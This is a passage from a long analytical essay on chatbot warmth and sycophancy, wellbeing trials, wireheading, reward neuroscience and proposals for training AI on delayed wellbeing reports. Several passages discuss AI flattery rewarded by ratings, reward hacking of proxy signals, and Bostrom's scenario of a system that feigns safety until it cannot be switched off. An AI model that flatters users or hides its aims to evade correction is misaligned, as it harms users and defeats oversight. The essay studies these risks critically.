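The warm versions lost almost two-thirds of their initial advantage. They became slightly less engaging with each conversation, while people gradually came to like the cold ones more. Ratings from a first conversation would therefore have overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later. Very warm versions were less popular than moderately warm ones, which also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about λ = 0.28, not far below the 0.5 of the most appealing version tested.

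Liking and wanting diverged on average, but only slightly. The sadness people felt when conversations ended rose in every group, and slightly faster in the groups with warm versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study as well as growing attachment. People with warm versions also wanted more AI companionship afterwards, which is harder to explain by the study's approaching end.

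Kirk and colleagues also compared how each participant's liking and wanting had changed, and found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. This combination was rarer than chance would produce, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. About 68% of participants came to want the chatbot more and about 41% came to like it less, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both.

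The comparison between versions is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared people who discussed personal problems with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, the estimate was one additional person for every 11. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and four weeks is a short time to develop an addiction.

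### Following a chatbot's advice

People who follow a pleasant chatbot's advice might still end up better off if the advice is good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions.

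Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than the control group, which had talked about hobbies, perhaps because thinking about problems is less pleasant. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been zero. Within the advice group, people whose chatbot knew their personal details did slightly better than the rest, but no better than the control group.

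People who had followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who hadn't. But the same was true in the control group, so the advice about personal problems may not have caused the difference. People who are ready to change something in their lives might be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

The paper's full title says that following AI advice "does not improve their well-being", but the trial supports only the narrower claim that advice did no more for people than a chat about hobbies. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so we can't tell whether both kinds of chat helped or neither did. A single twenty-minute conversation is also a small intervention, and even a wise friend might not improve someone's well-being much in that time.

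Participants may also have overstated how far they followed the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much participants actually chose to donate after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. People also seem to notice poor reasoning. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justifications were bad. High ratings therefore don't guarantee that a chatbot changes what people do.

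### Compared with no chatbot

Most of these trials compare one chatbot with another, which is the right way to test whether sycophancy or warmth has an effect. To test whether chatbots make people worse off than they would otherwise be, researchers need a group that doesn't use a chatbot. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* that a well-known trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had no such group, and that Ibrahim and colleagues included one but mainly report comparisons between chatbots.

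OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT researchers, summarises that trial. The researchers assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever kind they liked. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but also with less emotional dependence on the chatbot at moderate levels of use. Voice modes were associated with better wellbeing when people used them briefly, but worse wellbeing when people used them for long periods each day. The engaging voice produced no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which counts against the idea that anything that makes a chatbot more appealing is bad for its users.

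People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also did worse, but they chose how long to use it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this finding doesn't show that heavy use harms anyone.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who abstained for fourteen days were less lonely afterwards (a coefficient of −0.10, *p* = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising than those who abstained for one. Two weeks after going back to AI, they were still less lonely (−0.16, *p* = 0.02).

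Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, not for company. In their written answers, some said they had asked other people for help they would usually have got from a chatbot. If this explains the result, the harm doesn't come from flattery, and a candid chatbot could have the same effect if it were so useful that people no longer needed to ask colleagues for help. The evidence isn't strong, because participants knew which group they were in. Those who had given up AI may have made an effort to be sociable, or expected to feel better and answered accordingly.

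According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), Li and colleagues studied nearly 300 first-semester students over two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked every day to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A student surrounded by other new students can realistically text one of them instead of a chatbot, but someone who is housebound or awake at three in the morning may not have that option.

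### Evidence that chatbots help

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, though only temporarily. This finding is compatible with the student trial, because a conversation can cheer someone up every evening without making her any less lonely after two weeks. A hedonist would still count those evenings as a benefit.

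Durham University Business School's press release *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* describes research on 1,447 people in Britain and America. Users who saw their AI companion as attentive and non-judgemental tended to feel that they belonged and to think better of themselves, and both feelings were associated with less loneliness. Despite the title, the results it describes are associations, which could also arise if feeling less lonely leads people to view their chatbot more favourably.

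The evidence for therapy chatbots is better, because researchers have tested several in randomised trials. Woebot delivers material from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa adds structured exercises. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes earlier research on both as promising but uneven in quality. Therabot, a newer system whose training experts refined, generates its own replies. In a randomised trial, its users' symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more than those of people on a waiting list.

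These trials compared a chatbot with waiting for help, which is easier to improve on than another pleasant conversation, so they don't contradict Luettgau and colleagues. Therapy chatbots also have a different purpose. A therapist often has to ask people to do things they would rather avoid, and a system built around exercises can do the same, whereas a system that maximised its ratings after every message might learn not to ask. The success of therapy chatbots therefore shows that software can help people, but it is weak evidence about the effects of training on approval.

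Trials may also underestimate the benefits to people who actively want a chatbot's support, since researchers assign chatbots to people who might never have chosen one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that choice makes a difference. It also found that AI support shifted people's preferences whether or not they had chosen it, so using a chatbot may be part of why someone later wants one.

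### Small averages and large user bases

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period than any of the trials. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and the researchers' statistical correction for this can't rule out that people whose friendships were already failing turned to chatbots for company.

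An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues estimated that warm chatbots changed emotional health by between −0.05 and +0.05 standard deviations. If 3% of users declined by a full standard deviation, which would be severe, and the other 97% were unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.03, which is within that range. OpenAI's analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions suggests that this possibility deserves attention, because emotional conversations were rare overall but made up a large share of use for a small group. OpenAI warns that averages across the platform could miss effects on such people.

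Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably worry about the opposite case, in which a chatbot affects each person only slightly but has hundreds of millions of users. But multiplying their figure of 0.19 points by the number of users wouldn't give the total loss of wellbeing, because the figure is the difference in one kind of satisfaction between people who had a sycophantic chatbot and people who had a neutral one, after conversations designed to make sycophancy matter. The effect on a whole population also depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. An evening with a chatbot may be a loss for someone who would have phoned her sister, even if she rates it highly, and a gain for someone who would have been alone and miserable, even if the chatbot flatters her.

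## Would a society that left its wellbeing to technology choose artificial pleasure?

A chatbot can make an evening more pleasant, but only through words. Future technology may act on the brain directly, or imitate friendship and success much more convincingly. A society could then come to depend on artificial pleasure because a powerful AI system imposed it, or because people drifted into it through many small choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly distinguishes systems that pursue the wrong goals from systemic risks, which build up as people come to rely on AI and don't require any single system to misbehave. What people would choose matters a great deal in the case of drift, but a powerful system could impose artificial pleasure regardless.

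### A system that imposes pleasure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines programmers telling an AI system to make people smile. They expect it to tell jokes, but it could produce smiles more reliably by paralysing everyone's face in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keep people in what Bostrom calls a "bliss loop". The philosopher John Danaher retells these cases in an article for the IEET, a think tank.

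The AI Safety Book raises the same worry, that an AI system told to increase happiness might wirehead humanity. It cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. It might be simpler for a system to raise happiness directly in each of those moments than to improve a person's health, job and marriage.

The argument needs four premises:

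1. Developers give a system the aim of maximising happiness.
2. The system pursues that aim as written, even where its developers meant something else.
3. Direct stimulation produces more happiness than any other method available.
4. Nobody can stop the system.

The first doesn't describe today's chatbots, since developers train them on a mixture of signals, not just happiness. A company could still build such a system, and the evening happiness app would be a small step towards it.

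An obvious objection to Bostrom's second example is that a system clever enough to do all this would know that nobody meant electrodes. Bostrom agrees, but replies that its goal "is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant". It might even study what they meant in order to seem safe until they could no longer switch it off. This is a good reply if developers write the goal as a formula and the system maximises it. Danaher mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who objects that nobody has to build AI that way. Modern language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and feedback, and are unlikely to suggest facial paralysis to a user who asks to be cheered up. The objection therefore weakens Bostrom's examples more than the general worry, because training on ratings still rewards whatever raises the ratings, including flattery that nobody intended.

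In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader argues that a sensibly designed mind wouldn't maximise anything. People usually settle for an option that is good enough, and a system could do the same by aiming to raise everyone's happiness to 8 out of 10. It would then have no reason to maximise happiness, but electrodes might still be the easiest way to reach 8. Bostrom similarly argues that a system that needs only 95% confidence of success won't necessarily get there by a method humans would expect.

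The fourth premise is the hardest to assess. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of this part of the debate, because possibilities that sound outlandish now may or may not become likely with a very advanced AI.

If all four premises held, a hedonist could still say that the system had wronged people by ignoring their wishes, but would have to admit that it had made them better off. The textbook suggests that autonomy belongs on the list of things that are good for us, so that imposing an experience on someone would rarely improve their life. But it also notes that if nothing benefits a person unless she freely chooses and enjoys it, the other goods on the list may be redundant.

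### What electrodes have done so far

The third premise, that direct stimulation makes people happier than anything else could, is the only one with much experimental evidence. The research began when James Olds noticed by accident that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that researchers quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it worked energetically to do. Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery in 1954. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will pursue this stimulation over food and water. The electrodes seemed to have reached a pleasure centre.

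The psychiatrist Robert Heath tried something similar with patients in New Orleans. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, he reported in 1964 that stimulating the septal region, near the middle of the brain, had caused varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never orgasm. In 1970 he implanted electrodes in his best-known patient, called B-19 in the literature, partly in an attempt to "cure" him of homosexuality. The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his brain about 1,500 times in three hours, reported pleasure, and protested when the session ended.

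The same article nevertheless suggests that electrodes like his may cause craving without much pleasure. This suggestion relies on a distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has developed over several decades. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) divides reward into wanting, liking and learning. Wanting is the pull of a reward, liking is the pleasure of getting it, and learning is associating it with whatever predicts it.

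Since a rat can't describe its feelings, researchers judge how much it likes a taste from its facial expressions. Sweet tastes make rats, apes and newborn babies lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. If researchers block dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, rats work less hard to get sugar. But they lick their lips just as much when they taste it, even when researchers have completely destroyed the relevant dopamine pathways.

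The evidence from people is similar. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cites findings that chocolate milk tastes as good as ever to patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, and that cocaine remains pleasurable to people taking drugs that block dopamine. Mice with extra dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't seem to like it more than other mice do.

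An animal can even want something it has only ever disliked. *Wanting and liking* describes an experiment in which Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a signal meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When the researchers later made the rats salt-deficient, the rats were immediately drawn to the signal, though they had never yet found the salt pleasant.

So B-19's 1,500 presses in three hours don't show that he felt intense pleasure. His report of pleasure is some evidence that he enjoyed the stimulation, but it comes from one troubled patient and the doctor who was hoping to change him. Much of the evidence for the craving explanation comes from Berridge and his collaborators, and a rat's lip movements are indirect evidence of what it feels. That explanation still looks better supported than the idea that the electrodes produced bliss.

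Doctors now implant electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe depression. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that half of ten patients had responded after ten months. An earlier analysis found no significant improvement on items such as "inability to feel", but with only three patients it was very unlikely to detect one. The response rate is welcome news for people whom other treatments hadn't helped, but the effects reported in these studies don't resemble a bliss loop.

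Artificial bliss may still be possible. Berridge and Kringelbach describe small "hotspots" in rats' brains where injections of opioid drugs more than double the signs of liking, though the same drug injected a short distance away halves them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuitry for liking as smaller and more fragile than the circuitry for wanting, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires. A system that tried to wirehead people could therefore increase their desire much more easily than their enjoyment.

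### What a system would learn from a button

This matters for any system that infers what makes people happy from what they choose. Suppose that on a common scale a woman's wanting for an electrode is 9 and her liking for it is 1. For dinner with friends, her wanting is 5 and her liking is 6. If her choices follow her wanting, then under the standard model of noisy choice, with β set to 1, the probability that she picks the electrode is

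e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 98%.

A system built on the assumption that people choose what they enjoy would estimate that the electrode gives her 4 points more pleasure than the dinner, when it actually gives her 5 points less. Observing her for another year would make the system more confident in this mistake.

Asking her how she felt would probably help, since she could say that she had enjoyed the dinner more. But Berridge and Kringelbach warn that ratings of pleasure can also be inaccurate. People adjust their ratings to fit theories about how they ought to feel, and someone who has been through childbirth may rate the same pain lower than someone who hasn't. Researchers can instead look for objective signs of liking, such as facial expressions. These are useful in a laboratory where nobody is trying to produce them artificially, but a system told to maximise them would again produce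 the frozen smiles in Bostrom's example.

One commenter on *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine* replies that a proper machine would stimulate wanting, liking and learning together. Perhaps it could, but button presses alone can't distinguish that machine from one that stimulates only wanting. A society that relied on such evidence could end up with electrodes that make people want more stimulation without enjoying it, which even a hedonist would consider a disaster.

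### Does aiming at happiness defeat it?

Some philosophers have thought that even someone who wants only happiness shouldn't aim at it. John Stuart Mill wrote that if you ask yourself whether you are happy, "you cease to be so". Henry Sidgwick, who named this the paradox of hedonism, concluded that a sensible hedonist should put the aim out of mind for much of the time, but he didn't think the pursuit of pleasure was futile.

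Psychologists have tested the idea with mixed results. In 2003, Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein played Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* to volunteers. Those who tried to feel as happy as possible ended up less happy than those who just listened, and constantly rating their happiness also seemed to reduce it. In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues gave some women an article about the benefits of happiness. These women then enjoyed a cheerful film less than women who had read a different article, apparently because they were disappointed not to feel better.

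Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon found the opposite in 2013 using upbeat music by Aaron Copland. Volunteers who tried to become happier while listening to it were in better moods afterwards than those who only listened. Trying didn't help when the music was Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which few people find cheering. Effort may work when the activity is already pleasant and backfire when it isn't. All three experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about someone who spends years pursuing happiness.

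Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, concludes that the paradox is a practical problem that may or may not arise, and that it does not undermine hedonism as a theory of wellbeing. That seems right, because if thinking about happiness makes people unhappy, hedonism itself gives them a good reason to think about something else. Buscicchi also rejects a political version of the paradox, in which governments fail to make their citizens happy because they pursue that goal.

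An AI system could help people avoid the paradox. It could choose a walk with a friend for its effect on someone's mood and leave her free to think about the friend. But an app that asks every evening how happy she was would remind her to check her mood, and such checking seemed to do harm in the Stravinsky experiment. Direct stimulation of the brain, such as by a drug, avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't require the person to be absorbed in anything.

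### Drifting into it

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the most famous depiction of a society devoted to artificial pleasure. Its citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel low, watch films that they can feel as well as see, and are content. They take soma by choice, but their rulers grow them in bottles and condition them from infancy to like whatever life the state has planned for them, so they never had a chance to choose the society itself.

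Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, tells a story that needs no rulers. Geoffrey Miller is an evolutionary psychologist, and the Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we have seen no sign of other intelligent life. He suggests that the aliens "just get addicted to computer games". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave us desires for the cues of success in survival and reproduction, such as sweet tastes and attractive mates, because no animal can track that success directly.
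2. Technology can supply the cues without the success, and usually at lower cost.
3. These imitations improve faster than our resistance to them.
4. So people gradually put more time and money into their pleasures and less into their children, and most intelligent species die out.

The first two steps are plausible. Soda is cheaper than fresh juice, and watching a sitcom such as *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining friendships. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Miller's evidence for it is weak. He points out that electronics companies such as IBM, Hitachi and Toshiba usually received the most patents, while Boeing did not. But these companies also made business computers and heavy machinery, so their patents don't show that invention had moved from physical reality to entertainment. He also connects the printing press with novels and smaller families, but birth rates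 have fallen for many other reasons, including lower child mortality and women's education.

People have also sometimes become better at resisting an easy pleasure. Smoking has declined greatly in many rich countries since the 1960s through taxes, bans and changing social attitudes. The decline took decades, not the many generations that evolution would need.

Miller expects some families to resist. He thinks people who value hard work and child-rearing, and distrust virtual entertainment, will outbreed everyone else and "inherit the earth". If they start as 1% of the population and have three children per couple, while everyone else has one and a half, the ratio of resisters to others doubles each generation and they become a majority after seven. But if half their children leave for the life of games, their numbers shrink by a quarter each generation, like the population as a whole, and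 they stay at about 1%. Their success therefore depends heavily on how many of their children share their values. Miller's exception also weakens his answer to Fermi, because we would expect surviving lineages of serious, hard-working aliens to colonise the galaxy.

Other writers describe ways drift might become harder to reverse. *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* (2010) imagines beings who retreat into virtual worlds and reprogram their own goals one step at a time, until they could never want to leave. On a desire theory that counts only their present desires, nothing has gone wrong. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* considers new methods of stimulating the brain, not yet shown to exist, that could spread purely as knowledge, like the recipe for an extremely addictive drug that anyone could make at home. Governments can tax cigarettes and inspect factories,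 but a recipe would be much harder to control.

### The case for engineering happiness

The philosopher David Pearce thinks we should want much of this. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argues that value is a kind of experience with a biological basis, so biotechnology can increase it and eventually eliminate its opposite. He wants to redesign the brain so that people no longer suffer and their normal mood is far better than ours. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he reasons that some people are depressed all their lives, so it is hard to see why others couldn't be happy all theirs. He also denies that we need bad feelings to appreciate good ones.

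Pearce's proposal differs from a bliss loop because moods would still vary. Suppose a woman's mood now ranges from −5 on a terrible day to +5 on a wonderful one, and engineering raises that range to between +5 and +15. Her best day is still ten points better than her worst, whereas an electrode that held her at +15 would remove that difference. Keeping the difference partly answers an objection in Fight Aging!'s *The Hedonistic Imperative, Followed to the Ends of Paradise Engineering*, that pleasure and its absence help us judge how well we are using our time, because she could still tell which friends and which work suited her. But a drop from +15 to +5 might not make her pull her hand off a hot stove as quickly as pain does, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly.

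Reported happiness might not reflect the change. If she came to regard +5 as the worst that life could be, she would use the scale from 0 to 10 as before. A system that optimised her answers would then have no incentive to make the change, even though for a hedonist it might be the greatest improvement anyone had ever made to her life.

*Wirehead Hedonism* defends a similar view, but argues that feeling blissful needn't mean being "blissed-out". Drugs that raise dopamine also increase motivation and the desire for novelty, so happier people might lead more varied lives. It adds that safe drugs similar to ecstasy might make people more loving. This is a fair answer to the worry that happy people would be idle. But Berridge's results cast doubt on the argument about dopamine, because if dopamine mainly affects wanting, such drugs might make people more driven without making them much happier.

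If the engineering works, though, and people are healthy, kind, active and delighted with life, a hedonist can fairly ask what they have lost. Mill might have answered that they had lost the higher pleasures, such as those of poetry and thought. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* examines whether that answer is compatible with neuroscience. It describes a "bolt-on" view, on which an experience becomes pleasant when it activates a circuit that all pleasures share. The evidence so far suggests that quite different pleasures have a similar basis in the brain. If so, poetry may offer no kind of pleasure that an engineer couldn't add to a chore such as washing up. The same finding makes artificial pleasure less alarming in one respect, because people might not have to give up their activities to have it.

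### Is anything missing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues that people value other things besides happiness. In a 2007 essay he says he would rather make a scientific discovery than take a pill that gave him the joy of one. He later argued that a future missing just one of the things we value could be almost worthless, just as dialling nine of the ten digits in his phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% like him. His example, which Danaher quotes, is an alien species that shares nearly all our values but hardly gets bored. It might spend most of its resources replaying a single perfect experience with tiny variations.

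Most people would probably find that future disappointing. A hedonist need not, because the thousandth replay is as pleasant as the first. The hedonist can add that we pity the aliens only because we would be bored in their place. Yudkowsky's example shows how much a small omission can change what a powerful system does, but it doesn't establish that variety is good for beings who don't miss it.

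*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* supports Yudkowsky with evidence that wanting and liking have separate mechanisms, which suggests that people don't desire only pleasure. This is a good argument against psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain motivate us, but not against hedonism about wellbeing.

Grey and Segerie describe the risk that people will be safe and comfortable but have nothing meaningful to do because AI does everything better. They call risks of this kind "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for purpose in life. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that technology could make leisure pointless as well as work. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to spend years learning a language if a device could put it into their heads. He thinks they could still have pleasure, rich experiences of things like beauty, activities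 they do for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher is hopeful about games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still enjoy chess and improve at it. An objective list theorist can count their skill and their friendships at the club as real goods, and so rate their life above one in Nozick's tank. But a game can't easily replace being needed. A nurse whose patients no longer need her has lost something that a high chess rating doesn't restore, unless other people come to depend on her in new ways.

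A system that judged by reported happiness would have no reason to prefer a chess club to a drug that produced the same reported happiness, and it would supply the drug if that was cheaper.

### One leap or many steps

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, so a free society probably wouldn't vote to plug itself in. But people are more willing to stay in such a machine, when they imagine already being inside, than to enter one. If a society moved into the machine gradually, many of its members might stay.

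A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that moving *n* steps towards an artificial life brings a woman 3*n* in extra pleasure but causes *n*² in unease, because big changes frighten people disproportionately. She will refuse to take ten steps at once, since 30 − 100 = −70, but she will take a single step, since 3 − 1 = 2. If each new position comes to feel normal, she will take all ten, one after another. She won't go back either, because each step back would take away 3 in pleasure and cause 1 in unease.

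The result depends on the assumption about unease. If every change, however small, caused an unease of 4, she would refuse each step (3 − 4 = −1) but accept the leap (30 − 4 = 26). The first version seems closer to how people treat technology, since they try new apps without much thought but find the tank horrifying. More people accept a pleasure pill than the machine, which also fits the first version, though the pill differs from the machine in leaving them in touch with reality.

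Other people's choices could speed the process up. In Weijers's survey, more people said they should enter the machine if their family and friends had already done so. Each person who enters gives those outside a little less reason to stay. The same attachment could also hold a society back, because people may not want to enter while most of their friends are outside. It also makes the evidence that people would stay in the machine harder to interpret, since some of those who refused to leave may have been thinking of the people they knew there. None of these surveys followed anyone through a gradual change, so they make a stable drift plausible but don't show that it is likely.

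Gradual drift seems a much more realistic danger than a complete retreat into artificial pleasure, which some people will resist and societies can restrict where it does obvious harm. Drift needs no superintelligent system or single bad decision, and companies already profit from products that people find hard to put down. It is easier to imagine people spending a few more hours each year on things that compete for their attention. Those hours would tend to go to whatever people want most strongly, so a society could give up much of ordinary life without becoming any happier.

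## Can AI systems be aimed at wellbeing without distorting it?

An AI company that doesn't want to compete for people's evenings in this way needs a different goal. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long conversations.

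OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are probably a better guide than minutes, but they are ambiguous. Someone who returns every week with a new spreadsheet problem is presumably getting help, while someone who returns every night to ask whether her boyfriend still loves her may be getting more anxious. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to go back to a sycophantic chatbot, so a company that optimised return visits could reward flattery.

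OpenAI says its goals match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for years. This is plausible where people can tell whether ChatGPT has helped. They can check that a spreadsheet adds up, but they may never find out whether they were right to end a friendship on a chatbot's advice.

### Asking people later

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Companies would still train on preferences for coding, summarising and similar tasks. In the new mode, they would ask users days or weeks after a conversation whether they regretted what they did, saw their situation more clearly, or had made progress towards their goals. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the system, and train on them only once researchers had validated them.

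Their example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot replies that the other person is probably busy. Each such reply is comforting and not obviously wrong, so raters would approve of it. But after several weeks, the user may still not have considered whether the other person is interested. Asking the user a question a month later could reveal this.

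The earlier example of an app that divides ten units of effort between improving a user's life (*x*) and pleasing her when she answers (*y*) shows how much a delay could help. Maximising the evening score gave her a real gain of 1.41 out of a possible 3.16. Suppose the app instead asks a month later, when most of the pleasure has worn off:

later report = √*x* + ½√*y*, with *x* + *y* = 10.

The app now does best with *x* = 8 and *y* = 2, and her real gain is 2.83.

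Asking people later helps only if the system's influence fades in the meantime. If a chatbot has persuaded a woman that leaving her job was for the best, she may report no regret a month later, even if it wasn't. She can't know how her life would have gone if she had stayed. A system could also improve her reported progress by encouraging her to set easier goals. A later question wouldn't protect Carroll and colleagues' Bob either, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist and content with his life.

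### Which reply gets the credit?

Delayed answers are also hard to train on, because a company can't easily tell which of two hundred messages, if any, affected the answer. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

A reply's later effects on wellbeing can be much harder to detect than its immediate effects. Suppose one style of reply raises people's immediate ratings by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and ratings typically vary by about 2 points between people. A company that assigned the style at random would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If another style raises ratings a month later by 0.05 points, the company would need about 25,000 people in each group, because detecting an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test for one style, but training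 has to compare a vast number of different replies.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost. The cheapest kind scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider someone else's perspective, or comforts her without endorsing what she plans to do. This avoids the delay but relies on another proxy. A chatbot could learn to end every reply with "How do you think he sees it?" without helping users understand the other person's perspective. The researchers accept that someone would have to check these features against outcomes that matter.

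A more expensive method trains a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The system then gets credit after each reply:

credit = predicted outcome after the reply − predicted outcome before it.

Suppose the model initially predicts that a user will rate her situation 5 for clarity. After one reply the prediction rises to 9, perhaps because the model overrates flattery, so that reply earns +4. If she later answers 5, the system loses those 4 points. The total is always her actual answer minus the initial prediction, so in principle the system gains nothing overall by inflating the prediction. This technique, called potential-based shaping, gives more frequent feedback without changing which behaviour is best. But the correction depends on her real answer, so if the company saved money by treating the model's last prediction as the outcome, the flattering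 reply would keep its 4 points.

The most expensive method compares whole conversation histories and favours those that ended with less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to decide which reply helped, but the company needs many histories with known outcomes. It also needs to compare people with similar problems, since someone choosing a holiday will probably have less to regret than someone deciding whether to divorce.

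Companies that ask follow-up questions could collect a great deal of intimate information. Anderson and colleagues accept that the answers are noisy and sensitive, and want companies to collect as few as possible, with consent and privacy protections. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral, but it doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy. People who agree to answer may differ from those who don't, and someone whose life a chatbot has damaged may be especially unwilling to answer its maker's questions.

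### Gains that may not hide losses

A single later question can still omit things that matter. Ruan and colleagues propose measuring six dimensions of what they call flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine these into a weighted total *F* and define the return on flourishing as the change in *F* divided by the resources spent to achieve it. An organisation should normally approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

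1. The overall return is positive, compared with what would have happened without the system.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold that people agreed on beforehand.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative design.

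In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under these rules, the company would have to change the design, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay. Introducing the system in stages would also let the company compare units that had the AI with those still waiting for it.

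The table shows why thresholds matter, using three possible designs for a companion app and a minimum score of 5 in each dimension.

| | Emotional | Relational | Financial | Average | Geometric mean | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Design A | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6.33 | 5.65 | No |
| Design B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6.67 | 6.21 | No |
| Design C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.33 | Yes |

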